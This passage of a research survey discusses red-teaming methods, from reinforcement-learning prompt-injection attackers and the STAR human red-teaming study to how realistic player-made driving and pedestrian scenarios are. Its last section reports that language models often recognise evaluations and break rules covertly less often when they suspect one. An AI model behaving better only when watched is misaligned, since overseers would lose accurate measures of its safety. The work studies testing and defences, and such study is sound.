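To measure coverage of strategies rather than wording, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent. They condensed these descriptions into a set of basic strategies, then had a model rate from 0 to 1 how well the set explained attacks from outside the collection. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, while PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine intervals. The attacker with the extra reward reached about 0.60. This method measures coverage against another collection instead of a fixed list, but the researchers haven't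 checked the model's scores against human judgments.

The third attacker's collections gave the lowest failure counts in every setup, but they were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama-8B. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of variety and volume, and He et al. don't claim that poor coverage is the only cause of weak defences. Training on equal numbers of attacks from each collection would be a clearer test.

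Players who earn money for every success have a similar reason to repeat a working trick, and contest records show that some do. A crowd of people may still bring more varied ideas than a single program. The result is a reason to count kinds of attack before paying for more data, but it doesn't prove that human collections have the same effect. To test whether they do, a developer could take two samples of equal size from a contest, one with many strategies and one with few, and use each to train a copy of the same system.

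### Steering players towards the gaps

Once a developer knows which cells are empty, it can assign them to players. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried this with 225 people, who attacked one of Google's language models in 8,360 conversations. A program randomly assigned each player a rule to make the model break, a level of pressure to apply, and a type of use, such as looking for information. For rules about hate speech and stereotypes, it also assigned a demographic group defined by race, gender or both. Players chose the topic.

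The attacks were spread fairly evenly across these populations, except for a few groups from which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people. Assigning pairs also showed that some combinations of race and gender made the model significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes, even though no race or gender did so on its own. For example, the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men.

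Weidinger and colleagues then compared their conversations with two earlier collections, one from Anthropic and one from DEF CON, whose players had more freedom. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each and sorted everything into 20 groups by meaning. Their counts give the following comparison:

| | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the two groups on gender and race bias | 42% | 6% | 3% |
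| Share in the collection's three largest groups | 56% | 52% | 43% |
| Groups with at least 1% of its conversations | 13 | 14 | 16 |

The assignments appear to have moved players towards the chosen subjects, but the DEF CON conversations, collected under more open instructions, were spread somewhat more widely across the 20 groups. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the collections came from different players attacking different models.

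All three collections also missed much of what ordinary users had flagged. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of a sample of user-flagged conversations, but only about 1% of STAR and less of the other two. An organiser can therefore fill every cell it chose and still miss a common kind of failure.

Assignments also limit players' freedom. Weidinger and colleagues used at most five instructions at once because people can keep only a limited number in mind, and they acknowledge that experts may find it harder to use their skills under these constraints. Covering more combinations also requires more data. A developer that wants 50 cases for every combination of ten road types and ten kinds of road user needs 5,000 cases, and adding five types of weather raises this to 25,000.

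Organisers also choose how precisely to word an assignment. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted five sets of instructions from real exercises into 45 versions, and used them to generate 22,500 attacks on five models. Naming either a broad area of harm or one very specific harm produced more successful attacks than an intermediate description. Including examples was associated with more successes, and defining the harm with fewer. The attackers were language models, so people may respond differently. A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean wider coverage. Feffer and colleagues argue that organisers should publish their instructions, because these limit which harms an exercise can find.

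Rewarding players for new kinds of failure leaves them freer than assignments do. *PIPETTE* gave its third attacker a bonus only if an attack worked and the strategies already found didn't explain it. The researchers regularly updated the list of known strategies and kept the old ones, so the attacker couldn't earn the bonus again by returning to an earlier trick. Giving players smaller rewards for repeated tricks would work similarly. Unlike a bonus for chosen words or phrases, this doesn't require the organiser to know in advance what players should find.

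There is little evidence on how well rewards for novelty work with people. In 2024, Weidinger and colleagues noted that nobody had applied rewards for discovering important weaknesses to human attacks on generative AI. Players might also disguise an old trick to earn the full payment. An experiment could randomly split players into three groups, which would receive fixed assignments, rewards for novelty or a flat payment per failure. Reviewers who didn't know which group had made each case would then count the valid kinds of failure that each group found with the same budget.

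## How closely player-made situations match the real world

Rewarding players for finding new kinds of failure can also lead them to build scenes that would never happen on a road. For example, a player might build a scene in which a man waits behind a parked van, sprints out as the car arrives, stops in its lane and runs back. Before using this scene, a developer needs to know whether it is possible, given the sight lines and how fast people run. The developer also needs to know whether people ever behave this way, and whether the driving system receives the same signals as it would on a real street.

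A case can pass one of these checks and fail another. The street installation in Bristol gave its detector camera images of real people, but some crossed the road under traffic cones, which pedestrians rarely do. In CommonRoad-Game, a person drives the attacking car, but the simulator represents each vehicle as a rectangle. A developer who only wants to know whether a planner can fail may accept very unusual behaviour, as long as it is possible. Realistic behaviour matters most for a system that learns from players how real pedestrians will move.

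### Same values or same direction

*Beyond Basics*, a study of simulated vehicle dynamics, describes the two standards researchers use to judge whether people drive in a simulator as they do on roads. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure, such as speed, if its values don't differ statistically from those on the road. It has relative validity if a change in conditions has the same effect in both places. For example, drivers might go faster in the simulator than on the road, but if alcohol changes their driving in a similar way in both, the simulator has relative validity for the effect of alcohol.

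Relative validity is enough for some purposes, but not for predicting when a pedestrian will cross. Suppose pedestrians on a real street need a gap of 5 seconds to cross in front of a car and 6 seconds in front of a lorry, while players of a game need only 4 and 5 seconds. The game correctly shows that people leave more room for lorries. But a car trained on these players would predict that people will step out when they are going to wait, and would brake too often. If the players were more cautious than real pedestrians, the car would predict that people will wait when they are about to step out. A car moving at 30 km/h travels more than 8 metres in one second.

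Absolute validity is also easier to claim from a small study, because a small sample often fails to reveal a real difference. A developer should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule out a difference that large.

*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 studies that compared simulated driving with real driving. The simulators reached absolute or relative validity in about half of the studies and neither in a third. More lifelike simulators were not consistently more valid, so better graphics alone may not make a game's data more realistic.

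Comparisons of pedestrians also give conflicting results. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Angulo and colleagues filmed 153 pedestrians at a crossing in Virginia and studied 49 people in virtual reality. People appeared much more cautious in virtual reality, where the critical gap, roughly the shortest gap in traffic people will use, was 7 seconds, compared with 5.12 seconds on the street. Walking speed did not differ significantly.

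Feldstein and Dyszak (2020), in *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, found the opposite bias. Their 30 participants watched a vehicle approach and stepped back when they thought it was no longer safe to cross. In virtual reality, they stepped back when the vehicle was significantly fewer seconds away than in the real setting. Stepping back is a different task from crossing, which may explain part of the disagreement.

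A third comparison shows that even the direction of an effect can change between virtual reality and the real world. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024) compared how pedestrians in both settings crossed in front of an automated vehicle that could signal to them with a display. With the display off, people in virtual reality watched the vehicle for longer, so it was closer when they decided to cross. With the display on, this difference disappeared. On the real crossing, people responded more to the vehicle's braking than to its display, while in virtual reality they placed more trust in the display. A designer who relied only on the virtual results could choose the wrong signal.

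These biases point in different directions, so a developer can't correct player data by adding a fixed number of seconds to every gap. The developer needs to compare that particular game with a real street, for the behaviour they intend to use.

### The Walking Data

Holländer and colleagues attempted such a comparison with their street-crossing game, The Walking Data. A player earns 10 points for each lane crossed and 15 for each yellow block collected. Cars travel at about 30 km/h, plus or minus up to a third. Once the tutorial ends, any collision resets the player's score and position. The researchers analysed only the first six lanes, which form roads of one, two and three lanes in random order.

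The game first showed the street from above. The team later switched to the pedestrian's own view and collected data from each version for a week:

| | First-person view | Top view |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 47 | 31 |
| Games | 58 | 31 |
| Crossing decisions analysed | 92 | 62 |
| p-value for the car's distance | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| p-value for the car's speed | 0.314 | 0.432 |
| Players who waited in the middle of two-lane roads | 35% | 31% |

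In both versions of the game, the car's distance was the only statistically significant predictor of whether a player crossed. Speed, age and gender were not significant, although age came close in the first-person version. This agreed with earlier research suggesting that pedestrians judge a gap by how far away the car is rather than how fast it is going. Players also tended to choose safe routes over short ones, and all of them looked for cars, as pedestrians in China had done. Holländer and colleagues conclude that people behave similarly in the game and on the street, and that the first-person version is more realistic.

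The result for speed is weaker than it sounds, because 92 decisions were too few to show whether players judged cars by arrival time or ignored their speed. For a car 40 metres away at 30 km/h, which would arrive in 4.8 seconds, an extra 1 metre per second shortens the arrival time about as much as moving the car 4 to 5 metres closer. In the first-person data, each extra metre of distance adds 0.052 to the log odds of crossing, so players who judged purely by time should show a speed effect of about −0.2 to −0.25. The estimate was −0.164, with a standard error of 0.163, which is consistent with both that prediction and no effect.

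Even if players ignored speed, that might make the game less realistic. In Feldstein and Dyszak's experiment, people relied on the time until the vehicle would reach them in the real setting, but appeared to rely on distance and neglect speed in virtual reality. The game may therefore have reproduced a habit people have in front of screens. This matters most for fast cars, because someone who judges by distance will step out in front of a speeding car that a real pedestrian would let pass.

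The comparison for waiting in the road is even looser. The field study, from a two-lane road in China, reported only that "many" pedestrians ignored the traffic in the far lane and then had to wait in the middle. Holländer and colleagues argue that 35% and 31% match this description, but 20% or 60% could match it too. The difference between the two views is weak evidence that the first-person view is better, because with 47 players, a result of 35% is compatible with a true figure anywhere between about 21% and 49%.

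### What a crash costs the player

Resetting the score gives players of The Walking Data a reason to avoid collisions, but they lose little if they crash at the start of a game and a lot if they crash later. The researchers analysed only the first six lanes, where players have the least to lose.

*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) describes a way to estimate how seriously people take a crash. In the model, two parties approach the same spot and repeatedly choose to move fast or slow. Each loses a little for every moment of delay and much more for a collision. The researchers use people's choices to estimate how many seconds of delay those people would accept to avoid a collision.

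When pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, they behaved as if they would accept a delay of only about 3 seconds to avoid a collision. On that basis, it would make sense to accept a 10% risk of a collision to save anything over 0.3 seconds. When people crossed in front of a car in virtual reality, they behaved as if they would accept an almost unlimited delay. Camara and Fox conclude that virtual reality is much closer to real life. However, part of the difference may be because people risked colliding with another walker in the laboratory but with a car in virtual reality.

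A similar estimate would help to interpret data from a street-crossing game. If players act as though a crash delays them by only a few seconds, a developer shouldn't use their choices to predict how often real pedestrians take risks. The scenes could still be useful for testing, because a car has to respond correctly when someone steps out, whatever their reason.

The game's design and analysis also removed some of the behaviour a safety developer would most want, such as running out from behind a van. Players could move no faster than 1.42 metres per second, an average walking speed. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) cites field data in which real pedestrians average 1.58 metres per second while crossing, so even the fastest player was slower than an average person crossing a real road.

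Holländer and colleagues also dropped every game in which the player crossed fewer than six lanes, to exclude players who zigzagged, went back and forth or wandered to the edge of the map. The rule is sensible for studying typical pedestrians, but a drunk person may zigzag, and a child may turn back for a ball. It would also remove anyone who was hit in the third lane and gave up. The researchers don't report how many games they dropped, so we can't tell how much dangerous behaviour was lost. A developer building a safety dataset should keep such games, label them and exclude them only from estimates of ordinary behaviour.

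The researchers called their results an initial indication and planned to compare players' paths with those of real pedestrians. So far, the game shows that players do some of the things pedestrians do, but not how often, or that a system trained on players' movements would correctly predict a real pedestrian's.

### Comparing players with recorded traffic

Comparing the game with real traffic numerically requires the same measurement from both. Ransiek, Reis and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation*, note that researchers usually treat realism as the similarity between the simulated and real distributions. For pedestrians, this could mean comparing the full distribution of gaps in traffic they accepted, not just the average.

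One common measure of how much simulated behavior differs from real behavior is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(x) is the share of real crossings in category x and q(x) is the share in the simulation, the divergence is the sum of p(x) × log[p(x)/q(x)] over all categories. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* compares the gaps people accepted in virtual reality with gaps from a published field study, and reports a divergence of 0.17.

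A lower value means greater similarity, but it is hard to say what counts as low. Suppose half of real pedestrians accept gaps shorter than 5 seconds, but only 23% of people in the simulation do. Using natural logarithms, the divergence for this two-way split is also about 0.17, yet most developers would consider the difference large. Developers should therefore look at the distributions themselves, particularly at the shortest gaps.

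The same study compared walking speeds. Participants in virtual reality walked at 1.52 metres per second on the pavement and 1.68 while crossing, versus 1.48 and 1.58 in field data. People sped up when crossing in both settings, which is evidence of relative validity.

A game can match real data on each measure separately and still combine them unrealistically. It might have the right mix of walking speeds and the right mix of gaps in traffic, but its slowest walkers might take the shortest gaps. Ordinary crossings also dominate any comparison of whole distributions. If 990 of 1,000 crossings are uneventful and match well, the result will look good however unrealistic the other ten are.

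The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge applies this idea to whole traffic scenes. Entrants' models are given about a second of recorded traffic and simulate the next 8 seconds 32 times. The score depends on how likely the recorded motion is under the distribution of simulated motions, for features such as speed, acceleration, distance to other road users and collisions. This suits models of everyday traffic, but a model could score well without ever producing a single deliberate event such as a player-made ambush.

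A scene can also lose its realism when a developer reuses it. Recorded vehicles, such as those in scenes exported from CommonRoad-Game, can't react to a new car, and Ransiek and colleagues warn that this makes them seem more aggressive than real drivers. Vehicles that follow simple rules are instead too cautious. They often stop to avoid a collision, so they may abandon the manoeuvre that made a player's scene dangerous. A model trained on real drivers could react more naturally, but only in situations that resemble its training data.

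### Why filtering for likelihood removes real dangers

A developer can score each scene by how probable its movements are under a model of normal driving and discard the least probable, instead of comparing whole collections. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated attacker with a related preference for probable movements.

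The researchers first trained two networks against each other on recorded traffic. One drove a simulated car while the other tried to distinguish its driving from human driving. Once the first network drove convincingly, the researchers used it as the standard for human driving. They then trained an attacker with rewards for approaching and hitting the tested car, and further rewards for choosing actions the human-like driver might choose. For comparison, they trained another attacker without the rewards for human-like actions.

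The table shows results from 2,000 simulations with each attacker, along with the ranges for ordinary simulated traffic:

| | Ordinary traffic | Attacker rewarded only for danger | Attacker also rewarded for human-like driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (m/s²) | −3.09 to 2.08 | −6.69 to 10.58 | −4.94 to 6.25 |
| Steering (radians) | −0.73 to 0.72 | −3.38 to 3.15 | −1.64 to 1.58 |
| Collisions with the tested car | – | 62.84% | 42.17% |
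| Collisions with other vehicles | – | 9.09% | 5.79% |

The extra reward made the attacker's driving more plausible but reduced its collisions by about a third. It didn't guarantee that the driving was physically possible. A steering angle of 1.64 radians, or about 94 degrees, is far beyond what an ordinary car's front wheels can manage. A fixed steering limit would have caught this without a model of how people usually drive.

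How many collisions to give up for more realism is a matter of choice. Hao and colleagues give each attacker one score for naturalness and one for danger. If we weight the two equally, the more human-like attacker scores higher on the motorway (an average of 0.64 against 0.45) but lower at the junction (0.65 against 0.73).

The researchers also sorted the collisions by type and found that the extra reward had eliminated those they call "counter-intuitive", including side-on crashes and being hit from behind at extremely high speed. Yet a driver who runs a red light can cause a side-on crash, and one who falls asleep on a motorway can hit another car from behind at that speed. Both kinds of crash are rare in ordinary traffic, but a driving system should still be able to reduce the harm they cause.

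The model had little chance to learn about such events. When Hao and colleagues collected examples of human driving, they excluded runs that ended early because the car had a collision or left the road. They also limited acceleration to between −5 and 3 m/s², although a car can brake harder than that in an emergency. These choices make normal driving easier to learn, but they also make an emergency stop look unnatural.

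*TrafficGamer* (Qiao, Quan and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem. It notes that models which imitate recorded drivers make larger errors in high-risk situations because the recordings contain so few of them. Its own simulator keeps vehicles within a "reasonable range" of actions to prevent sudden acceleration and sharp turns, even though some real drivers do both, often just before a crash.

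Recording more real driving improves coverage of rare events only slowly. The motorway dataset that de Gelder and colleagues examined covers a little over 40,000 km. If a dangerous event happens once every million kilometres, there is about a 96% chance that a dataset of this size doesn't include it. A model trained on that data may assign the event no higher probability than two cars reversing into each other at full speed. A filter strict enough to remove the reversing cars will probably also remove the rare but real event, and player-made cases are valuable largely because they can include such events.

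It would be safer to separate impossible scenes from rare ones. A developer can reject scenes that break fixed limits on grip, steering, running speed or reaction time, and compare the remaining unusual ones with crash reports. The developer can then use each scene's likelihood to decide how much weight it gets, as Feng and colleagues did in their highway test. This keeps rare cases such as the sleeping driver in the collection without treating them as common.

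### When people really do attack the system

Defenders of adversarial games can reply that some of this behaviour also occurs on real streets. Camara and Fox cite a survey, an analysis of video and a theoretical model that all suggest pedestrians may take advantage of cars that always give way. If everyone on a busy street did so, the car would never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. A player who steps out because the car has stopped every time before may therefore be a good guide to how people will behave once they learn that it always gives way.

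People have also deliberately interfered with robotaxis. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars, which made the cars stop until someone removed the cone. A year earlier, a reviewer might have found a similar trick in a game far-fetched, and a model of normal driving would have assigned it a probability near zero.

But these incidents suggest that only some kinds of player-made situations are realistic. The activists wanted to stop the car without being hit. A game that rewards collisions encourages players to throw themselves under the wheels, which very few people do. A more realistic game would give points for delaying or trapping the car and deduct many points for being hit. It would also track the effects on other people, since a car that stops for a cone may keep its passengers safe but block an ambulance.

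A few well-known incidents aren't enough to estimate how common such behaviour is either. Its frequency may also depend on how the car behaves. In the model that Camara and Fox describe, a car that sometimes refuses to yield discourages pedestrians from stepping out. They recognise that programming a car to hit someone occasionally would be unethical, and discuss milder deterrents such as sounding the horn or moving uncomfortably close. Pedestrians would adapt to whichever deterrent a company chose, so data from players who faced the earlier version of the car would gradually become less realistic.

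### Language models that recognise a test

Player-made attacks on language-model agents raise fewer doubts about whether the players' behaviour is realistic, because criminals also send agents hostile text. The more serious doubt is that an agent reads everything in its surroundings, which may include clues that the scene is artificial.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best models did much better than chance, but not as well as people. Both models and people recognised tests more easily when the transcript showed an agent carrying out a task than when it showed a chat. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

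Recognising a test can also change what a model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and that this awareness made them less likely to break rules covertly.

If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, its measured failure rate could be far from its real one. Suppose an agent obeys 2% of hostile instructions when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of contest scenes, it will fail in 3.6% of them. If it suspects one in only 5% of real tasks, it will fail in 9.6% of comparable real attacks. Contests could also overstate the failure rate, since a model may obey a hostile instruction because it treats the scene as fictional and the action as harmless.

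A model could easily tell some contest scenes from real use. In Tensor Trust, access to an account depends on a model replying "access granted", but few real accounts work this way. A pharmacy's agent seldom receives an order for 1,250 vials of insulin at ten times the permitted price. Training on such cases may make a model more careful when a conversation looks like a contest but help less elsewhere. A developer can check for this by placing the same attack in a bare contest scene and in a copy of a real working session, with old emails, unfinished tasks and irrelevant files. If the agent fails more often in the copied session, it is less safe than its contest results suggest.

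Players could help build more convincing scenes. A platform might show reviewers a mixture of real and player-made sessions and pay the builders whose sessions the reviewers mistake for real ones. But this risks the same problem as the likelihood filter, because reviewers who have never seen a real fraud may reject one as implausible. The platform would need to include records of actual attacks in the mixture and count how often reviewers call them fake.
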